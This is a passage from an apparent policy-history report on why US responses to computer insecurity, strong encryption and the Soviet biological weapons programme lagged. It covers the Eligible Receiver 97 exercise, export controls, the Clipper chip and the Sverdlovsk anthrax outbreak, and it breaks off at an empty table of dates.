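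The critics did not deny that federal computers were insecure. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's report on a bill to change the arrangement, *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), summarised a survey by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The GAO examined 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies and found all 25 vulnerable. Only five had at least some physical, technical and administrative protection.

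The Computer Security Act, which took effect in January 1988, moved responsibility for securing unclassified civilian systems to the National Bureau of Standards and left classified and certain military systems with the NSA. It also required agencies to train their staff and write a security plan for each sensitive system. Johnson notes that the Bureau lacked the NSA's expertise, but the law let it draw on the NSA's advice.

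Congress had a sound reason to separate the two jobs, because an agency that breaks into computers may not want everyone's computers to be secure. But the law divided responsibility between an organisation with the skill and one with the authority. Two years later, GAO's *Computer Security* (1990) reviewed the plans and found that the governmentwide planning process had had limited impact.

### The Morris worm

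On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It spread by guessing weak passwords and using flaws in common programs for email and for looking up users. Morris apparently did not intend to do damage. His worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, in case an administrator had faked the answer. The copies piled up until machines slowed to a halt. The usual estimate is that the worm infected about 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet, but that was little better than a guess.

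Universities and laboratories worked out a defence themselves and shared it. The National Security Archive lists accounts dated six days later from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Berkeley, Harvard, Los Alamos and the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency paid for an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate such work. A court convicted Morris under a 1986 computer crime law. His father was chief scientist at the NSA's computer security centre, so the government's leading experts already knew about such flaws before the worm.

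### Eligible Receiver 97

From 9 to 13 June 1997, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff held their first large exercise to test how the country would respond to an attack on its information systems. An NSA red team played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba, trying to make the United States change its policies towards those countries. The defenders came from the military, the CIA, the FBI and several civilian departments.

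The red team used ordinary equipment and hacking tools that anyone could find on the internet. The Joint Chiefs' briefing *Exercise Eligible Receiver 97* divides its attacks into two phases:

| | Targets | Real or simulated | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Electric power and emergency telephone lines in eight cities and on the Hawaiian island of Oahu | Simulated, from an assessment of real weaknesses | Entry through the systems that control power equipment; overloading of telephone lines |
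| Phase II | The Pentagon's command centre, Pacific Command and other military headquarters | Real intrusions | Entering computers, changing and removing data, interrupting email and telephones |

*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) presents newly released documents that suggest a third phase, with physical attacks. People playing North Korean special forces hijacked a real ship at sea. In the scenario, terrorists attacked satellite tracking stations on Guam and Hawaii and took four hostages, while hackers struck civilian power systems.

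Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said that the team had the defenders "on the run by the third day" and did only about 30 per cent of what it could have done. The intrusions significantly affected the military's ability to command its forces. The exercise was strong evidence that the Pentagon's own networks were vulnerable, but much weaker evidence about the power grid, because nobody switched off any electricity and the supposed blackouts depended on the assessors' judgement of what would work.

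Major General Byron of the Marine Corps observed that the defenders could not easily tell crimes from attacks directed by a foreign state. The police and the FBI were responsible for dealing with crimes, and the military for dealing with attacks by a state. The Joint Chiefs found that nobody coordinated the defence of the Pentagon's networks as a whole, and that national decisions were made too slowly to keep up with the attacks. The military could barely detect intrusions and had great difficulty identifying who was behind them.

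Much of the exercise was still secret when Martelle wrote. Censors had blacked out all of Byron's remarks on tactical and strategic focus and most of one set of briefing slides, and released only an edited version of the after-action video. Michael Sare, the retired Navy captain who had led the red team, had requested many of the documents. He was surprised that the government had not released everything after more than twenty years.

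### Solar Sunrise, Moonlight Maze and the first cyber command

In February 1998 intruders broke into a series of military computers while American forces were preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. They exploited a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system, planted a program to collect data and returned later to retrieve it. They obtained many passwords. The connections passed through Harvard, the United Arab Emirates and other places, so investigators could not tell where the intrusions came from. Officials thought hackers were the most likely culprits but also considered a coordinated attack linked to the Gulf.

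On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California. Israeli police later arrested a hacker known as "the Analyzer", who may have coached them. The case, code-named Solar Sunrise, confirmed most of what Eligible Receiver had found, including poor detection and difficulty identifying attackers. It was also a partial false alarm, because the boys had not damaged anything. In their briefing, the Joint Chiefs asked what "determined and sophisticated attackers" could do if teenagers could manage this.

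In a series of intrusions known as Moonlight Maze, intruders copied large quantities of unclassified but sensitive files from military, government and university computers over at least two years. The earliest item in the National Security Archive's file on the case is a Navy incident report from October 1996, and investigators were still gathering evidence in 1999. They traced the activity to Russia, and American officials travelled to Moscow to ask for help, which they received only briefly.

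In December 1998 the Pentagon set up a joint task force to defend its networks. General John Campbell commanded it and reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Until then, a small cell within the Joint Staff had handled major incidents. Martelle attributes the change directly to Eligible Receiver. But the task force began work eighteen months after the exercise, and by then Solar Sunrise had shown that outsiders could exploit the same weaknesses. The Pentagon probably saw the need for reform from the red team's work and the urgency from the two boys' intrusions. After several reorganisations the task force became part of US Cyber Command, which began work in 2010 and became a full combatant command in 2018.

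### Why recognition did not bring security

Companies and local utilities own most of the networks that matter to the country. In October 1997, a presidential commission under Robert Marsh, a retired Air Force general, reported on the danger to power, telecommunications and similar services. The people who wrote its report had been briefed on the red team's results. NIETP's *National Authority*, a page from an NSA training programme, describes President Clinton's directive PDD-63 of May 1998 as the plan of action on the commission's findings. The directive aimed to protect critical systems within five years, mainly through voluntary cooperation and industry groups that would share information, with regulation as a last resort.

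Ware's prediction about owners explains why voluntary measures were likely to fall short. Suppose a power company faces a 5 per cent chance each year of an attack that would cost it $2 million and its customers another $60 million. The company's expected annual loss is $100,000 (0.05 × $2 million), but the combined expected loss for the company and its customers is $3.1 million (0.05 × $62 million). A defence that stopped the attack for $500,000 a year would leave them better off by an average of $2.6 million a year overall, but the company would be $400,000 a year worse off if it paid for the defence alone.

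Private ownership can be only part of the explanation, because the government's own computers were vulnerable too. The GAO found them poorly protected in 1985, and the Solar Sunrise intruders exploited a known flaw in Pentagon machines. Security costs money and makes systems awkward to use, so public officials also neglect it. Complex software also contains more flaws than its makers can find. Binding rules have helped in some cases, and American electricity companies have had mandatory standards since the late 2000s. But when the Environmental Protection Agency told states in 2023 to check the cybersecurity of water systems, several states and water industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction.

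Intelligence agencies have a further reason to leave some flaws unrepaired. An agency that discovers a flaw can report it to the manufacturer to be fixed, or keep it secret and use it to spy. The same software runs in Washington, Moscow and Beijing, so a repair protects everyone who installs it, including the agency's adversaries.

Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It used several flaws in Windows that Microsoft did not know about. Journalists have reported that the United States and Israel built it, but neither government has acknowledged doing so. The plant was not connected to the internet, but the worm apparently got in on portable drives, so even physical isolation was not a reliable defence.

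The danger of keeping flaws secret became clearer in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an NSA tool for breaking into Windows. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. That June, Russian military intelligence used the tool in NotPetya, malware it spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. NotPetya wiped computers around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, the White House estimated. It also used stolen passwords to reach patched computers, so the NSA was not solely to blame.

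Capable intruders can stay hidden for years. In February 2024 American and allied agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt services in a future conflict, which China denies. Because the group uses the same tools as network administrators, defenders struggle to detect it or to be sure they have removed it. Investigators found that it had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts.

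The hacking group Salt Typhoon, which came to light in 2024, spied on at least nine American telecommunications companies. It reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps, so access built for the police also became useful to foreign spies. By August 2025 the FBI had counted victims in 80 countries. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks, but reversed the ruling that November, citing steps the companies had agreed to take. American carriers therefore entered 2026 with voluntary commitments instead of that rule, similar to the voluntary approach PDD-63 took in 1998.

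### Dates for attacks on computers

| Warning | Recognition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 1967: Ware's paper on shared computers | February 1970: the Defense Science Board task force reports | January 1981: the Department of Defense Computer Security Center opens |

By these dates, the United States took almost three years to recognise the danger and nearly fourteen to respond. Which event counts as the response is debatable. In December 1972 the Pentagon issued binding security requirements for computers that handled classified information. Counting these as the response would cut the delay to under six years, but they covered only part of the danger and created no central organisation to test whether systems met them. The delay was more than seventeen years if the response was NSDD-145, the first presidential policy to cover computers in general, and almost thirty-two if it was the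 joint task force of December 1998, the first command with the job of defending military networks against an attack in progress.

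## Why did export controls fail to contain strong encryption?

The NSA had two jobs, protecting American communications and reading foreign ones, and strong encryption brought them into open conflict. From 1977 the agency tried to slow the spread of ciphers it could not break. Export controls helped keep strong encryption out of most ordinary software for about two decades. They eventually failed because researchers had published the methods, anyone could copy the software, and companies needed strong encryption to do business online.

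With a conventional cipher, sender and receiver use the same secret key, so they must first exchange it by a safe route such as a courier. Public-key cryptography removes that step. Each user publishes one key of a pair and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key will decrypt it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in November 1976. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised a practical version called RSA. In RSA the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and the private key depends on the primes themselves. A computer can easily multiply two primes of a hundred digits each, but nobody knew how to recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

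Until the 1970s the most advanced cryptography was classified, and the NSA controlled most of what Americans knew about it. Diffie and Hellman's technique then let strangers communicate in secret without any government's help. The agency regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes.

The NSA had also just helped shape the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for government and business that became official in 1977. The agency wanted a 48-bit key and settled on 56 bits with IBM, the designer. Critics suspected the NSA of building in a hidden way to break the cipher. Dickie George, a senior NSA official, denied this in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), and he was probably right, since some of the agency's changes made the cipher stronger. But the short key was a deliberate compromise. Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's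 director in July 1977, later said the aim was to protect users against everyone except a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort.

### A letter, two secrecy orders and a voluntary system

In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the academic research in cryptography, to discuss its grants. The foundation agreed to let the agency comment on proposals but kept the power to decide which to fund. The NSA had already reviewed the proposal that led to RSA and missed its significance because the wording was too general.

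That July Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers, giving only his home address. He argued that arms export regulations covered cryptography, so authors needed government approval before publishing or presenting such work. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but he warned Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him. He also advised against letting graduate students speak because they would be harder to defend. At a symposium in October, two of Hellman's students stood on stage while he presented their papers, and the government took no action. A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, and the press coverage probably brought the research more readers.

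A 1951 law let the Patent Office forbid inventors to disclose their inventions, but these secrecy orders could stop only people who applied for patents. In 1978 the office issued one to George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he described it to anyone but federal agents. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) records that, after protests, the government lifted both orders within the year.

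Inman's lawyers then drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years. Violators would have faced prison. Johnson calls the bill "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted less Pentagon control over trade and research.

Persuasion worked better for a time. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director and warned of "serious dangers" from the uncontrolled spread of cryptologic information. A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel agreed on a voluntary system. Authors would send papers to the agency when they sent them to a journal, and the agency could ask for changes or delay. A five-member committee would hear disputes, but nobody had to comply. Hellman voted for the plan, while Davida dissented because he feared it would lead to compulsion. By 1982 the NSA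 had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and the authors settled both cases with the agency.

The system was manageable because the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" might get past review. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the arrangement "fell apart" after a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied, although the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes it as still in effect.

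### Encryption as a munition

Export law gave the government much more power over products than it had over papers. The government had classed all cryptography as a munition after the Second World War, when armies and governments were almost the only buyers. An exporter needed a State Department licence that named the customer, and the NSA advised on each decision. Officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get an equivalent product elsewhere.

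These rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, where anyone could legally use it. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that American computer companies made more than half their sales abroad and did not want the expense of two versions of a product, so many sold the weaker version to everybody. Diffie was not a neutral observer, but the FBI told the National Research Council much the same, that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products at home. Netscape sold Americans a boxed web browser with 128-bit keys, but far more of them used the downloadable version, which had 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too.

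The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 deal between government and industry, which gave mass-market software quick export approval if its keys were no longer than that. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key. The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise.

In summer 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The following January an MIT undergraduate took eight days with a single machine that cost $83,000. It tried about 830,000 keys a second, so a search of every key would have taken

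2⁴⁰ / 830,000 ≈ 1.3 million seconds ≈ 15 days

At that speed, finding a 56-bit key would take up to about 2,750 years, 65,536 times as long as for a 40-bit key. Longer keys added almost nothing to the cost of the software, so customers saw no reason to accept short ones.

The 40-bit export limit also caused problems for the NSA. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to pick out the messages worth recording, and it could no longer do this properly if even a few per cent of the world's traffic used 40-bit keys.

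### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone for the general market, which would have obstructed police wiretaps. The White House responded on 16 April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which used an NSA cipher with an 80-bit key and was much stronger than DES. Federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split into parts, and investigators with legal authority could obtain the parts to listen to calls.

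The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, although almost all the written comments it had received opposed the plan. AT&T built the chip into a telephone, but few people bought it. A criminal could choose another product, and a foreign company had little reason to want one whose keys were held by the US government.

Officials tried again under the name "key recovery", because "key escrow" had a bad reputation. For two years from the start of 1997, companies could export DES products fairly freely if they promised to develop systems that allowed someone to recover the keys. The government relaxed the rules on 56-bit products in September 1998, before the two years were up.

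### PGP and the right to publish code

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and released it in 1991. PGP's keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and the program soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before prosecutors dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the instructions as a programmer writes them, as a book in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government did not try to stop the book, so it had to argue that people could freely export code on paper but needed a licence to export the same code on a disk.

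Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged that position in court. He wanted to publish an encryption program online without a licence and argued that the First Amendment protected it as speech. A district court agreed in 1996, and so did a panel of the federal appeals court in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government issued new export rules. In April 2000 another appeals court held, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that source code is protected speech, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. The courts never permanently struck down the controls, but their rulings made it risky for the government to keep defending them.

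### The retreat of 1996 to 2000

In 1996 a National Research Council study requested by Congress concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks, and that companies should be able to export DES products easily. Many critics of the controls had expected the study's sixteen experts, thirteen of whom had security clearances, to side with the government. Later that year President Clinton moved most encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls.

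The administration still hoped that other countries would adopt similar limits. In 1998 it persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group, to exempt mass-market encryption products from controls only if their keys were no longer than 64 bits. But each member decided for itself how to apply the controls. Reports about ECHELON, an American-led interception network, then convinced many European governments that their citizens and companies needed protection from American eavesdropping.

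By September 1999 a bill to free encryption exports had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. The administration announced that it would relax the rules itself, avoiding a law that would have permanently removed its control. From 14 January 2000 companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, except in countries the United States listed as supporting terrorism. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* traces these steps. Tighter rules remained for sales to foreign governments and for equipment that protects large communications networks, the main targets of American interception.

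Part of the pressure to relax the controls came from inside the government. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but manufacturers would not build in strong encryption unless they could also export it.

### What the delay bought and what it cost

Officials had good reasons for concern. NSA analysts feared that public discussion would prompt governments, especially in the Third World, to buy better cipher machines. Some American equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and rivals might have learned from new theory how to attack it. Widespread encryption would also make important messages harder to pick out, since, as *It Came From Planet Clipper* points out, encrypting a message had once been a sign that the sender had something to hide.

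Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that they expected to lose access eventually. They wanted to delay that loss, and the council found they had partly succeeded. American companies dominated the software market, and few foreign firms offered encryption inside general-purpose products. A survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but many of the foreign ones the council examined had serious flaws, including a British program that accepted a one-character key.

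It is uncertain how much of the delay the controls caused. Few Americans used encryption either, although nothing prevented them. Inman said decades later that foreign traffic had stayed readable longer than he expected because "there was no demand" for encryption outside governments. Major powers used their own ciphers, so the controls mostly affected less capable targets. Only classified records could show what intelligence this produced.

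Some of the harm became clear in 2015, when researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK in March and Logjam in May. The 1990s rules had also capped public keys in exportable software at 512 bits, and web standards included a weak mode to comply with that limit. Many servers and browsers still supported this mode fifteen years after the rules changed. An attacker who controlled the connection between them could trick them into using a 512-bit key, break it and read the traffic. FREAK worked on RSA keys and Logjam on Diffie-Hellman keys. In 2023 researchers found a related weakness in TETRA, a radio standard used by police and emergency services.

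These flaws are one reason that Vermeer's RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), treats encryption as a cautionary tale. He thinks the government did well when it sought researchers' agreement, as it did over voluntary review, and badly once it pressed on without industry's consent. By his account, determined users got strong encryption anyway, while American companies lost sales, ordinary users had weaker security and the NSA lost public trust. The lost sales are the least certain of these harms, because the National Research Council found in 1996 that foreign suppliers had not yet filled the gap.

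The controls worked for a time because a few large American companies supplied most of the world's software. Officials could regulate those companies, though they could never control the mathematics. Anyone abroad with one copy of a program could make unlimited perfect copies, as is also true of open-weight AI models. Once volunteers in many countries could add encryption to free software, and online trade had given millions of law-abiding people a reason to want it, officials no longer had a small group of suppliers to regulate. Encryption hardware was easier to control because customs officers could treat it much like any other munition.

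### Dates for the spread of encryption

| Warning | Recognition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July 1977: Meyer's letter on the spread of cryptographic research | Winter of 1977–78: a panel of senior NSA officials concludes that the agency must act | 1980: voluntary review of research papers begins |

By these dates, the government took about three years to respond to the danger that public cryptography would cut off American intelligence. The review only loosely counts as a response, because authors could ignore it. If only binding rules count, there was no delay, because encryption was already on the munitions list when Meyer wrote his letter. The government then kept the export controls for another twenty-two and a half years.

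## Why did the ban on biological weapons not expose the Soviet programme?

In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but it gave nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. The Soviet Union then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme known, much of it in institutes that passed as civilian. American intelligence agencies suspected a violation by early 1980, but they learned how large the programme was only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

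### Why Nixon gave up the weapons

The American programme began during the Second World War, partly out of fear that Germany and Japan had their own. By the late 1960s, large trials at sea had persuaded its scientists that an attack could cause casualties over a very wide area. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, notes that Nixon ended it just as 25 years of effort had succeeded.

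The US biological weapons programme had also become hard to defend in public. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) quotes the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin on its experiments, in which researchers exposed volunteer soldiers to disease and released stand-ins for germs in the New York subway. Criticism grew during the Vietnam War. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, expected more of it, so in April 1969 he asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons.

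Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, supplied some of the arguments. He sent papers on the high risks and limited uses of biological weapons to Henry Kissinger, a former colleague who was now Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson and others who shared his view reasoned that the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so biological weapons added little. Biological weapons also depended on the weather and acted slowly, and no commander could be sure of the result. Nuclear weapons were so expensive that few countries could build them, which protected the countries that had them. Biological weapons needed no enrichment plants, so if the United States perfected them, it would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale and lose some of its own advantage.

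The American argument for giving up biological weapons did not depend on trusting the Soviet Union, because a country with nuclear weapons did not need biological ones, even if its rival kept its own. Its weak point was the assumption that other governments would follow the American example, since a poor country might want a cheap weapon whatever the United States did.

Little opposition remained by the time the National Security Council met on 18 November. Nixon's science adviser wanted to destroy all the stocks, and the State Department supported Laird's proposal to keep only defensive research. Nixon announced the decision on 25 November. He also saw its political value, and the next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved it.

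In February 1970 Nixon extended his renunciation of biological weapons to toxins, the poisons that living things make, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its stockpile. The decision still allowed research on offensive uses where defenders needed it. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small store of germs and toxins in breach of the order.

### A treaty that depends on purpose

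The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.

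Under this definition, the same culture of bacteria can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons laboratory. An inspector would have to judge what the staff meant to do with it. The accounting that nuclear inspectors rely on would be little help, because a tiny unrecorded sample of microbes can grow into a large stock.

The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Moscow would not accept foreign inspectors, and Western governments doubted that inspections would work. The United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons, so it seemed to lose little by accepting a treaty without verification.

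### Biopreparat

In the early 1970s the Soviet government began moving biological weapons research into civilian institutions, some of them created for the purpose. It ran them through Biopreparat, an organisation whose official business was civilian biotechnology. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a massive research system that included work on genetically engineered pathogens. Western biologists had only just begun to splice genes. The armed forces also kept their own laboratories, including Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg.

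Soviet officials suspected that the United States had never stopped its biological weapons programme. The exception for defensive research is a more plausible source of their early suspicion than the 1975 revelations about the CIA's secret store, because an outsider could not tell where defensive research ended and weapons work began. Wampler thinks the revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet programme, but its expansion had started before they came out. They may have helped to justify it later.

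### The deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt published the first report, a brief one, that October. CIA analysts had heard similar rumours and knew of a suspected weapons institute in the city, but they found too little evidence to blame it for the outbreak.

American agencies then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). In March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) concluded that the evidence "points strongly to an illegal store of biological agents". The Soviet news agency Tass replied that the victims had eaten tainted meat.

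The Soviet explanation had some basis. Anthrax was endemic in the area, and vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. The CIA asked Meselson to examine its evidence, most of which came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and he doubted it. American analysts could not explain why deaths from one release of spores continued for nearly two months, so they supposed that some victims had inhaled spores and others had later eaten meat from infected cattle. But Meselson found no sign of the intestinal disease that infected meat should have caused, which made him distrust the sources. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual.

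A second American accusation made the one about Sverdlovsk less believable. From the early 1980s the Reagan administration said that Soviet allies in Southeast Asia were attacking people with a toxin known as "yellow rain". Investigators, including Meselson, eventually found the charge unsubstantiated. This gave scientists some reason to doubt the agencies on Sverdlovsk too. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet doctors to present the Soviet explanation of Sverdlovsk in the United States, and called it "completely plausible". The following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

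### Pasechnik, Yeltsin and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described the whole Soviet programme, and Britain quietly shared his account with Washington. President Bush did not raise it with Mikhail Gorbachev when they met in Malta that December. The Berlin Wall had just fallen, and the future of Germany was undecided.

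Soviet papers that Hoffman obtained show officials arguing over how much to admit. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed to tell the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation, and to exchange some information. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict every earlier denial, and the Foreign Ministry backed down within a day. On 14 May the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry, sent Gorbachev a very selective history of the programme. If Soviet officials were misleading even Gorbachev, foreign analysts had little hope of learning the truth from official contacts.

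Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze was still denying the programme in August 1990. American and British experts visited Soviet sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious.

Russia admitted the violation only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, its president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In February 1992 he told Bush that the outbreak there had come from a military accident and that the Soviet Union had violated the convention, and he said so publicly that May. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States later that year and described a programme larger than the Reagan administration had alleged. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. An American team first saw it in 1995.

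### How the field study fixed the source

Yeltsin's statement did not settle the scientific question, and a senior Russian general was still denying what he had said in 1998. The best independent evidence came from Meselson's team, which visited Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and August 1993.

The researchers interviewed survivors and relatives and mapped where each victim had lived and worked. Most victims had been in a narrow strip running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, whereas bad meat would have made people ill wherever its customers were scattered. Livestock had died farther out along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction shortly before people fell ill. The team published these results in *Science* as *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994).

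Two other findings removed the earlier objections. Tissue slides that Russian doctors had kept showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. Rediscovered studies from the 1950s indicated that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness, so a single release could explain two months of deaths without any infected meat.

The amount released remained in dispute. Meselson's group estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, while the DIA had suggested up to 10 kilograms. The difference mattered because a gram could have come from defensive research, which the convention allows. William Patrick, a veteran of the American programme, said he and other experts "hooted" at the low figure. Alibek said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. His account is better evidence of the site's purpose than either estimate, because a plant producing on that scale could also have a small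 leak.

### What analysts had right and wrong

| Question | Western intelligence before 1989 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the outbreak | Compound 19 | Correct |
| Cause of the release | Reports of an explosion | Maintenance staff had not replaced a filter |
| Route of infection | Spores in the air, then infected meat | Spores in the air |
| Deaths | 40 to 60 in the first rumours, up to 2,000 later | At least 68 |
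| The wider programme | Illegal, and growing | Illegal, and larger than alleged |
| "Yellow rain" | A Soviet toxin that had killed thousands | Unsubstantiated |

The agencies were right about the main point, although part of their reasoning was wrong. Their confidence also varied more from claim to claim than the public accusations suggested. In 1981 an interagency group thought it highly probable that the Soviet Union still had anthrax for use in war, but only "possible" that an active weapons programme continued at Sverdlovsk.

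Satellites could do little to reduce that uncertainty. A weapons laboratory needs much the same equipment, staff and safety precautions as a vaccine plant and, unlike a nuclear test, normally gives off no telltale debris. Suppose a country has 1,000 biological plants, ten of which make weapons. Analysts find a suspicious feature, such as a guarded fence, at nine of the weapons plants and 99 of the other 990. Only nine of their 108 suspects, or about 8 per cent, make weapons. To identify those nine, analysts would need information from someone who had worked inside or an accident that exposed the work.

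### Was renunciation a mistake?

Critics can point out that the United States destroyed its weapons while its main rival expanded production. By acting alone, Nixon gave up the chance to offer the destruction of American stocks in exchange for inspections. The decision also broke up a group of specialists who knew what a weapons programme looked like, which may have made the Soviet one harder to recognise. The convention also let the Soviet Union pose as a law-abiding member for two decades.

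Defenders of the ban reply that an American stockpile would not have revealed Biopreparat or stopped it. Soviet leaders had refused inspectors over nuclear weapons in 1946, when far more was at stake, so bargaining with Nixon's stocks would probably not have secured much access. Nuclear weapons still deterred a Soviet attack. The ban also gave Washington and London a legal basis for their protest in 1990, and gave Yeltsin a commitment to return to. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. This fits Meselson's argument about poorer countries, although such weapons might have stayed rare anyway because they are hard to use.

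The defenders of Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons have the better case. The more serious mistake was to treat a treaty without inspectors as if it had settled the matter. Nixon could have renounced the weapons and still spent more on finding out what the Soviet Union was doing.

### Verification talks up to 2026

In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's biological sites. Western teams saw civilian institutes but never entered the Russian military laboratories, and the visits ended within a few years. After the Gulf War, the United Nations gave inspectors in Iraq very wide powers. They did better, but still needed four years to force Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons.

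Members of the convention spent the later 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added monitoring. The George W. Bush administration rejected it in July 2001 because officials doubted that it could detect cheating and feared that it would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets. The doubt about detection was reasonable after Biopreparat, but on-site visits can make cheating riskier even if they cannot rule it out.

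Members held no formal talks on verification for the next two decades. Instead, they exchange voluntary yearly declarations about their laboratories and related matters, and a government hiding a weapons programme can leave it out. CBW Events (2025) counted a record 117 declarations for that year, from about three-fifths of the convention's 189 members.

A conference in 2022 set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and verification was one of its seven topics. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had provisionally agreed on about 93 per cent of a draft report. But the group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia had objected at recent sessions. The United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification measures. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process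 risks imploding". The group had five working days left to finish, at its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

Even if all states agreed to the draft, it would not introduce inspections. It would create bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation, and another working group to discuss verification. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the convention still provides no way to verify compliance.

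### Dates for the Soviet programme

| Warning | Recognition | Response |
|---|---|---|
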